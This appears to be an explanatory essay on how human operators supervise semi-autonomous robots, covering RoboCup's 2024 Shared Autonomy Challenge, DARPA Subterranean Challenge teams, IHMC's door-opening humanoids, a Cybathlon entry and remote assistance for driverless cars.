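In SPQR Team (2024), the operator sent the robot to a position rather than steering it directly, because of network delay and because the operator might not grasp the whole situation in time. The operator could also press buttons to influence the autonomous teammate, for example by asking it for the ball, so the operated robot acted partly as a coach. SPQR Team also trained a model on videos and game records from earlier competitions to predict where the players and the ball would be a moment later. These predictions could compensate for some of the delay, although a wrong one might show the operator an open space that is about to close.

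The Nao Devils' operator also used mouse clicks to tell the robot where to walk, kick or pass. As Nao Devils' *Shared Autonomy Challenge* (2024) explains, the operator could overrule the software's decision about which robot should chase the ball. This could stop both robots from going for the ball, so that one stayed free to receive a pass. The team's attacking plan also suited the scoring, since the autonomous robot was to pass while there was enough time and shoot only near the end.

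The table gives each team's total from RoboCup's *Standard Platform League Results 2024* (2024) and its place in the main competition, where all the robots were autonomous. It leaves out HTWK Robots, who scored two points in five matches and finished second in the main competition. HTWK Robots (2024) released the code for their entry that October.

| Team | How the operator mainly gave commands | Points | Matches | Main competition |
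|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Human | Clicks and keys for destinations, kicks and passes | 52 | 5 | 1st |
| Nao Devils | Clicks for destinations, kicks and passes | 8 | 5 | 6th |
| SPQR Team | Destinations and strategy buttons | 5 | 5 | 5th |
| Bembelbots | Direct steering | 2 | 5 | 7th |
| rUNSWift | Direct steering, with switches to autonomous play | 2 | 6 | 8th |
| Naova | Direct steering | 1 | 5 | 4th in the second division |
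| HULKs | Game controller that overrode path planning | 0 | 6 | 4th |
| R-ZWEI Kickers | Direct steering and prepared behaviours | 0 | 6 | 2nd in the second division |

The three teams that relied on destinations scored the most, which fits SPQR Team's reasoning about delay, but the point totals are small. The Nao Devils scored five of their eight points in one match, against the HULKs. Most teams had trouble completing even one pass. In the 19 matches without B-Human, the two sides together averaged one point per match, and eight matches ended 0:0.

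### B-Human's digital twin

B-Human based its console on log replay, which its developers normally use to find faults. B-Human's *Shared Autonomy Challenge* describes how the team gave the operator a digital twin, a virtual copy that moves as the real robot moves:

1. Ten times a second, the robot sends a packet in the same format as part of a log file. The packet contains compressed camera pictures, joint angles, the state of the game, and the estimated positions of the robot, its teammate, the ball and any obstacles.
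2. SimRobot feeds the packet into a second copy of the robot's software, as it would when replaying a recording.
3. The copy animates the twin and draws the robot's beliefs around it, using drawing code that the developers already had.
4. The operator's command travels back to the robot, which includes its current command in its next packets so that the display can show it.

The operator could therefore see most of what a developer sees of the robot during the match, and the team had to write few new displays. If the robot misjudged its position, the twin still showed the robot in the wrong place. B-Human also warns that the camera pictures and the 3D drawings have different perspectives, so one object may appear in two places.

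*B-Human's Approach for the Shared Autonomy Challenge*, by Thielke, Deiß and Röfer, presents two ways to control the robot. One combines a gamepad with a view over the robot's shoulder, and the other combines a mouse and keyboard with a map seen from above. In the competition, B-Human used the mouse and keyboard with both views on the screen. The operator clicked a spot to send the robot there, held a key while clicking to make it kick or dribble there, and used another key to make it pass to its teammate. The operator could also turn the robot's head with the arrow keys and return the head to automatic control with the space bar.

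Some of the console's features addressed problems that the novices in O'Keeffe's experiment faced. The map marked the spot where the teammate planned to walk, so the operator could pass there without guessing. The over-the-shoulder view showed an arrow when the teammate was playing the ball, as a signal to keep away. With the gamepad, the robot could replace an order it couldn't carry out, for instance by contesting the ball with an opponent instead of passing. An operator who disagreed could press in the left stick to enforce the original order. Such a button would have helped the novices, who could only click again.

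The console and the robot connected automatically. The computer broadcast its commands to the whole network on a channel that depended on the team's number, and the robot replied to whichever computer had sent them. The team could therefore replace a broken laptop or robot during a match without changing any settings. But B-Human describes no check on who sent a command, and its start-up script accepts a different team number. This setup is convenient at a supervised competition, but in a less controlled setting it could let a stranger steer the robot.

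### Changing a teammate's tactics by hiding a kick

B-Human's operator could also change what the autonomous teammate did. The team reused an existing part of the robots' messages for this instead of adding a new command.

The method depended on a rule of the main competition that also applied in the challenge. Under RoboCup's *SPL Rules 2024* (2024), a goal counts only if two different robots of the scoring team have deliberately played the ball since the last restart, such as a kick-off. According to B-Human's *Change Log* (2024), each robot therefore sends its teammates the time of its last kick. A robot may shoot if a teammate has kicked the ball since the restart, and otherwise it passes or dribbles.

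When B-Human attacked in the challenge, the switch worked as follows:

1. The operated robot kicks the ball but leaves the kick out of its messages.
2. The teammate receives the ball and finds no record of a kick by another robot since the restart.
3. Its software concludes that a goal would not count, so it passes the ball back.
4. When the operator wants a goal, they tick a box labelled "allow goals". The operated robot then reports its kicks truthfully, and the teammate may shoot.

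The passing continues until the operator ticks the box. The teammate needed little new code because its software already handled cases where a shot was not allowed.

When B-Human attacked, a reported kick meant that the teammate was allowed to shoot. B-Human's robots could not score when defending, so the team used the same report for a different purpose in that half. The teammate started as goalkeeper, and a reported kick, real or not, was its signal to leave the goal and join in the passing.

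This shortcut is risky because one piece of data is used both as a fact and as an order. Suppose a developer replays a match to find out why the teammate never shot. The video shows the operated robot kicking the ball six times, but its messages record no kicks. If the developer did not know about the switch, they would probably look for a fault in the code that detects kicks. Any other code that used the time of the last kick, for example to predict where the ball was rolling, would also receive a false value.

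A lost message could cause similar confusion. If the report of a kick never arrives, the teammate cannot tell whether the message was lost or the operator wants more passes. In attack this is harmless because the robots just keep passing, but in defence the teammate would stay in goal while the operator waited for it upfield. A separate entry in the message for the operator's chosen tactic would avoid both problems without requiring extra messages.

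B-Human hardly tested the switch in games. The autonomous robot began the team's first defending half as a real goalkeeper. In all later games it played the passing tactic from the start, even when B-Human was defending.

### Why the score does not measure the interface

B-Human won all five of its games and scored 52 points, all from passes. The other eight teams scored 20 points combined. B-Human's results ranged from 4:1 against SPQR Team to 18:0 against rUNSWift. Each game had three minutes of play, and the team completed a pass about every 17 seconds.

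B-Human was also much the best team without an operator, so its success with one may not be due to the digital twin. According to DFKI's *Bremen Is World Champion* (2024), it scored 86 goals in the tournament and conceded one. A pass needs a robot that reaches the ball first, kicks accurately and stays on its feet, and a teammate that can do the same. B-Human's robots did all this better than the others, with or without an operator. The team had also recognised that passing earned more than shooting, and its operator may have been more skilled or better trained.

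Strong autonomous software was not enough, however. HTWK Robots and the HULKs finished second and fourth in the main competition but together scored only two points in the challenge. Their consoles may have limited them, or they may have spent less time preparing for a side contest. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because each team brought its own robots, software, tactics, operator and console, and no team changed one while keeping the rest the same.

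B-Human could have run a better comparison in its simulator, which includes a scene with both teams and a console for each operated robot. The team had built both mouse and gamepad controls, so the same operators could have used the mouse in some attacks and the gamepad in others, in varied order, with the same robots and tactics. In a third set of attacks, a second autonomous robot could have replaced the operated one to provide the missing baseline, though the contest rules did not allow this.

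### After the challenge

In 2025, RoboCup replaced the contest with one in which an autonomous robot had to kick a ball that rolled off a ramp. Team members could start the robot and tell it where the ramp was by pressing its buttons or sensors, but after that it acted alone, without network communication. In a second new contest, teams could present work that would help the whole league. The suggested projects included a common simulator and a standard log file format, which would make it easier for teams to share debugging tools.

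The first match between humanoid teams of eleven, which B-Human won in July 2026, also had no human operators. Both teams used robots from Booster Robotics. RoboCup's president, Ubbo Visser, credits the advance to the combination of new humanoid hardware and AI.

A person would find it much harder to direct eleven robots than three. The novices with the allocation authority gave about 48 orders in ten minutes. At that rate, each of eleven robots would get an order about every 2 minutes and 17 seconds. The operator would have to direct groups of robots or choose tactics for the whole team, and leave nearly every decision about the ball to the robots.

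## Lessons from robots in the field

Disaster sites have too few trained rescuers for every robot to have its own driver, so one person may have to look after several. Operators of rescue robots have as little attention to spare as the novices who each ran three soccer robots, and they also have to cope with rubble, darkness and radio links that fail underground.

### A display that changes with the level of autonomy

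In *A HMI Supporting Adjustable Autonomy of Rescue Robots*, Birk and Pfingsthorn present a human-machine interface (HMI) that lets one rescuer supervise several robots. They follow Olsen and Goodrich in dividing the operator's job into four steps: picking a robot to help, understanding its situation, planning a remedy and giving the commands. They designed the interface mainly to shorten the second and fourth steps.

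Each item on the screen has an importance value. When the operator chooses a mode such as "direct driving" or "map-based driving", the program resets all the values and each item responds in its own way. A video picture may grow, the map may fade, and a control may disappear if its value falls below a threshold. Operators can therefore also tell from the layout which mode is active. They can change the values themselves, because planning a robot's way out of trouble may require a display that the mode has shrunk.

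The paper shows pictures of one laboratory test run but reports no trial with users, so the benefits are only what the designers expect. The obvious risk is that the program hides data that suddenly becomes important. For example, an operator steering one robot usually doesn't need another robot's camera feed, but would need it if it showed a survivor. The program can keep forwarding chosen types of data from robots the operator has not selected, which would reduce this risk if the designer chose the right types.

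### Previewing each movement

After the 2013 virtual contest, DARPA held its Robotics Challenge with physical robots, ending with finals in 2015. Calvert, a member of the IHMC team, recalls in the dissertation *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) that 20 people worked for years to get one robot through eight tasks by teleoperation. For tasks such as getting out of a car, the operators again stepped through prepared movements, previewing the next ones before sending them because a fall could lose the competition.

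A preview can show that an arm is about to hit a door frame, but not that the floor is more slippery than the software assumes. Calvert, a developer, believes that previews made the operator and robot more reliable together, but this is a judgement, not a measured result. Operators do need some protection from their own mistakes. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which people contributed to more than half of robot failures.

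### One supervisor underground

DARPA's next robotics contest, the Subterranean Challenge (2017–2021), sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Teams could use any number of robots, but only one person could command them and see their data during a run (*UAVs Beneath the Surface*, 2022). According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy.

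In the final, held in Kentucky in September 2021, each team had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins. Teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres. Team CERBERUS and a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break.

MARBLE, a team from the University of Colorado, came third with 18 points. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team's supervisor ran two four-legged Spots and two wheeled Huskies. The Huskies could drop radio relays. A robot that lost its link kept exploring and later came back into range to report.

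The robots' own reports earned 11 of the 18 points. The supervisor earned two more by correcting the positions in reports and five by spotting objects that the software had missed in camera pictures. But because of the workload, the supervisor missed three objects even though the information about them had arrived.

After launching the robots, the supervisor took over by joystick five times:

| Robot | Time spent steering | Purpose | Result |
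|---|---|---|---|
| First Spot | 4 min | Enter a narrow cave corridor | The robot reached a small cavern and found objects there |
| Second Spot | 9 min 58 s | Get through fog in a tunnel | The robot explored new areas by itself and found objects there |
| First Husky | 24 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |
| First Spot | 3 min 20 s | Walk down a set of stairs | Failed because the link kept dropping |
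| Second Husky | 21 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |

The first two interventions led to eight points. The paper's text attributes six of them to the fog and two to the corridor, but its table reverses these numbers. The net gain may have been smaller than eight, because before one takeover the robot's software had planned a path to a different unexplored area, where it might have found other objects.

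Biggie and colleagues call the robots highly autonomous, and the figures support this when measured by robot time. According to the times in the paper, the four robots spent a combined total of about 176 minutes in the course in working order, and the supervisor steered them for about 18 of those minutes, or a tenth. But those 18 minutes were 30 per cent of the supervisor's hour. The team used only four robots so that one person could keep track of them. It did not test whether a fifth would have helped, and calculating fan-out from average times would not have settled the question, because averages hide long interruptions such as the patch of fog that took ten minutes.

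### What the operator added

Robinson and colleagues used CSIRO's robots to measure what an operator contributes. They built three courses at a test site in Brisbane, each with 16 hidden objects. On each course, two expert operators ran a 30-minute mission with full control of three or four robots. They then ran a second in which the robots chose where to go and the operator could only check their reports. The mission records give these numbers of objects found within the time limit:

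| Course and operator | Operator could take control | Operator only checked reports |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total, of 96 | 90 | 79 |

The paper gives the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that an operator reported after time had run out.

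Seven of the 11 extra finds came from one pair of missions on course 2, where an added obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots got stuck there in the mission without operator control, but in the matching mission the operator intervened and got them past it. The other five pairs total 76 finds with operator control and 72 without, so these operators were valuable mainly when the robots got stuck.

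The robots spent 70 per cent of mission time in "directed autonomy", in which the operator assigns a task or marks an area as a priority and the robots decide which of them should go. Operators steered the robots directly, by teleoperation, for far less of the time, although the paper gives the share as 1.25 per cent in one place and 7.6 per cent in another.

Operators also rated their mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could direct the robots. With that control, a robot's report waited an average of 1 minute 43 seconds for the operator to look at it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds without it. Electric Elves had the same difficulty with well-informed people who answered late. However, the mission with full control always came first, so operators already knew the course in the second, which probably sped up their checking. There were also only two operators,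 both highly experienced, so the results may not apply to a rescue worker with a week's training.

### A humanoid that learns doors from its operator

In IHMC's more recent work, a person can edit a robot's behaviour during a run. Calvert's dissertation lists 20 requirements for such a system. Three of them, observability, predictability and directability, come from coactive design, though Calvert extends directability from the robot's movements to its plan and its model of the world. For debugging, the system should send messages to the operator's screen, make failed actions stand out and record important values over time. For testing, a program should be able to run behaviours without an operator, in simulation or on the robot.

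In the finished system, the operator builds a behaviour as a tree of actions, such as walking to a door and turning its handle. The program runs on the robot, and the operator's screen stays synchronised with it. A pointer marks the next action, which the operator can preview, run, adjust and retry while the robot stands at the door. Once the steps work, the robot can run the whole tree by itself.

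Calvert left out the standard behaviour-tree tick that restarts from the root each time. An operator who is adjusting the turn of a handle needs the program to stay at that step. Returning to the root could also be dangerous when the robot is halfway through a doorway, because it may be holding back a spring-loaded door and cannot safely drop the task. Without this restart, the robot returns to an earlier step only if the operator has added a check and a jump to that step.

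In a test with Alex, IHMC's electric humanoid, a person spoiled four of the robot's attempts to open a door and then stood in the doorway. Alex opened the door on the fifth attempt, waited for the person to move and walked through. The whole run took 65 seconds.

The system also ran three longer tests of reliability:

| Robot and task | Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
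| Alex walks up to a push door and opens it | 11 | 24% |
| Alex walks up to a pull door and opens it | 12 | 22% |
| Unitree H1-2, already at a pull door, opens it | 32 | 9% |

The last column gives the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, assuming the attempts are independent. None of these tests included walking through the door. Calvert explains that the walking software was not reliable enough and that a fall could have wrecked the robot. The concern was reasonable, since an earlier robot, Nadia, fell in 2024 while going through the third of three doors in a row.

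The dissertation also reports how long an expert took to create or change a behaviour. Building the Unitree robot's door-opening behaviour from an empty tree took 32 minutes. Getting Alex all the way through a pull door for the first time took just over 11 hours of work, spread over five days. Adapting that behaviour to a different door in a break room took 1 hour 54 minutes.

Calvert estimates that the system is 50 to 100 times faster for this work than DoorMan, a system that learns to open doors in simulation. Calvert estimated DoorMan's side of the comparison from a published description, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

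Two incidents in the timed sessions give better evidence about debugging. In the first, Alex's right arm swung backwards as the robot walked through a door. The operator changed the arm's movement about a minute later, and the robot completed the task automatically within ten minutes of the fault. In the second, the software failed while loading a large door behaviour into another tree. The operator had to edit a file by hand and restart both the interface and the robot's autonomy program, although runtime editing is supposed to avoid restarts. The edit and restarts took 24 minutes of a 74-minute session.

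| Requirement | Evidence in the dissertation | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Directability | Timed sessions in which an operator created and changed behaviours | Good for experts |
| Observability and predictability | Live displays and previews | No comparison with an operator who lacked them |
| Debuggability | Repairs during the timed sessions, and a simulator that replays recorded camera data | Individual cases, with no count of faults found or missed |
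| Testability | The same simulator also runs automated tests | No figures on what these tests caught |
| Reliability | The three runs of successful openings | Good for opening doors, but not for walking through them |
| Ease of learning | A usage guide and a few trained operators | No test with beginners |

Calvert judges that the system meets the requirements for debugging and testing. It has tools for both, but nobody has measured whether they find faults faster than other tools.

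### A mouth joystick and two robots

Some operators need a robot because they cannot use their hands. In the robot race at Cybathlon 2024, a competition for assistive technology, people with severe motor impairments used robots for everyday tasks such as collecting a parcel and emptying a dishwasher. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry from ETH Zurich, which completed nine of ten tasks within the time limit. Its operator, Samuel Kunz, used a wheelchair and commanded two four-legged robots, each with an arm.

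Kunz steered with a joystick held at the mouth. Each robot can move in nine independent ways, three with its body and six with its arm, but the joystick has only two axes. The team therefore divided manual control into three modes, one for walking, one for using the arm at tables, and one for using it on objects near the floor. Blowing or sucking on a mouthpiece changed the mode and worked the gripper, and a chin button switched between the robots.

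The software handled work that needed less precision, such as walking to an object and getting into position to reach it, and Kunz then did the delicate part. The researchers note that, with current cameras, it is almost impossible for a robot to grasp very thin or transparent objects by itself. The team used traded control to prevent conflicting commands.

For trials in Kunz's home, where there was only one robot, the team changed the chin button's function. Pressing it cancels whatever the robot is doing and disconnects the joystick, and Kunz can press it again to regain control. This protects against both accidental mouth movements and software errors.

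Scheidemann and colleagues report that greater autonomy reduced the operator's mental load. But Kunz had helped develop the controls over several months, so the race result shows what a practised user can do. A newcomer might find the modes much harder to remember.

### Advising a machine or driving it

The difference between directing CSIRO's robots and steering them also matters for driverless cars. In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the car or suggests a route, and the car's software still drives. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. If a car has stopped behind a parked van, a remote assistant could confirm that the van is not about to move and mark a path around it, and the car would then wait for a gap in the traffic. A remote driver would have to judge the gap through the car's cameras.

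As with soccer robots, delay matters more for steering than for advice. A car covers about 0.8 m in 0.3 seconds at 10 km/h, but 4.2 m at 50 km/h, so a low speed limit makes remote driving safer. If a remote assistant's link fails when the car has already stopped, the car can stay where it is, provided it isn't blocking an ambulance or standing on a railway crossing. Advice can still cause an accident if the assistant misreads the picture and the car follows the advice unconditionally, so the car's software should keep checking for obstacles.

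Published intervention rates are hard to compare without a definition of what counts as an intervention. MARBLE's mission could be described as needing five interventions an hour, 30 per cent of the supervisor's time or 10 per cent of the robots' time. None of these figures includes the time spent checking reports. Similarly, a car company could truthfully report that nobody had steered its cars, even if its staff had spent all day responding to the cars' requests for guidance.

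A video of a humanoid robot doing a chore may not show who is in control. Calvert's history of IHMC's demonstrations labels each one to separate teleoperation and supervised work from autonomous behaviour. In 2023, the humanoid Nadia picked up a can of soup and put it down again in 1 minute 46 seconds, but an operator supervised every step and had to retry the grip by hand. In 2026, Alex sorted coloured balls by itself while people added balls and took one away. Only Alex could have left its operator free to do something else. A customer can estimate how much labour a humanoid saves by asking how many minutes of a person's time each hour of its work requires.

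### Where the cases agree and disagree

Robots in the field need to keep working without a good connection. MARBLE's team first built its robots to explore alone, then added coordination and supervision on top, much as NASA's 3T developers had advised. The Zurich team didn't use its voice commands in the race because they needed an internet connection and made the operator wait. Kunz could still use them at home, where a delay mattered less.

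Teams also need to protect the operator's attention. In earlier rounds of the Subterranean Challenge, CERBERUS's supervisor used different computers for different robots. For the final, the team replaced them with a single computer. CSIRO's robots compared their own sightings over time before reporting, so the supervisor did not have to check the same object repeatedly. Both teams finished at the top, but teams differed in so many other ways that their scores can't show how much these measures helped.

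Direct control is worth keeping even if operators rarely need it. MARBLE's team had not planned to send live video to the supervisor but added it with a simple change of settings. The supervisor then used the video to steer through the fog and to find five objects the software had missed.

Developers and operators disagree about how readily a person should step in. Two successful takeovers led to eight of MARBLE's 18 points, and its developers conclude that a person should look for opportunities to take over. One of CSIRO's operators drew the opposite lesson from watching the robots work alone: "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene".

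The difference probably comes from the courses. MARBLE's robots failed to reach about half of theirs, so a person who could get one past an obstacle gave it new areas to explore. CSIRO's robots could reach most of the test site unaided, and the researchers had placed radio relays there beforehand. An operator should therefore first check whether the robot is stuck or merely taking a different route, and then whether the link is good enough to help. MARBLE's robot needed help at the stairs, but the supervisor steered for more than three minutes over a failing link and gained nothing.
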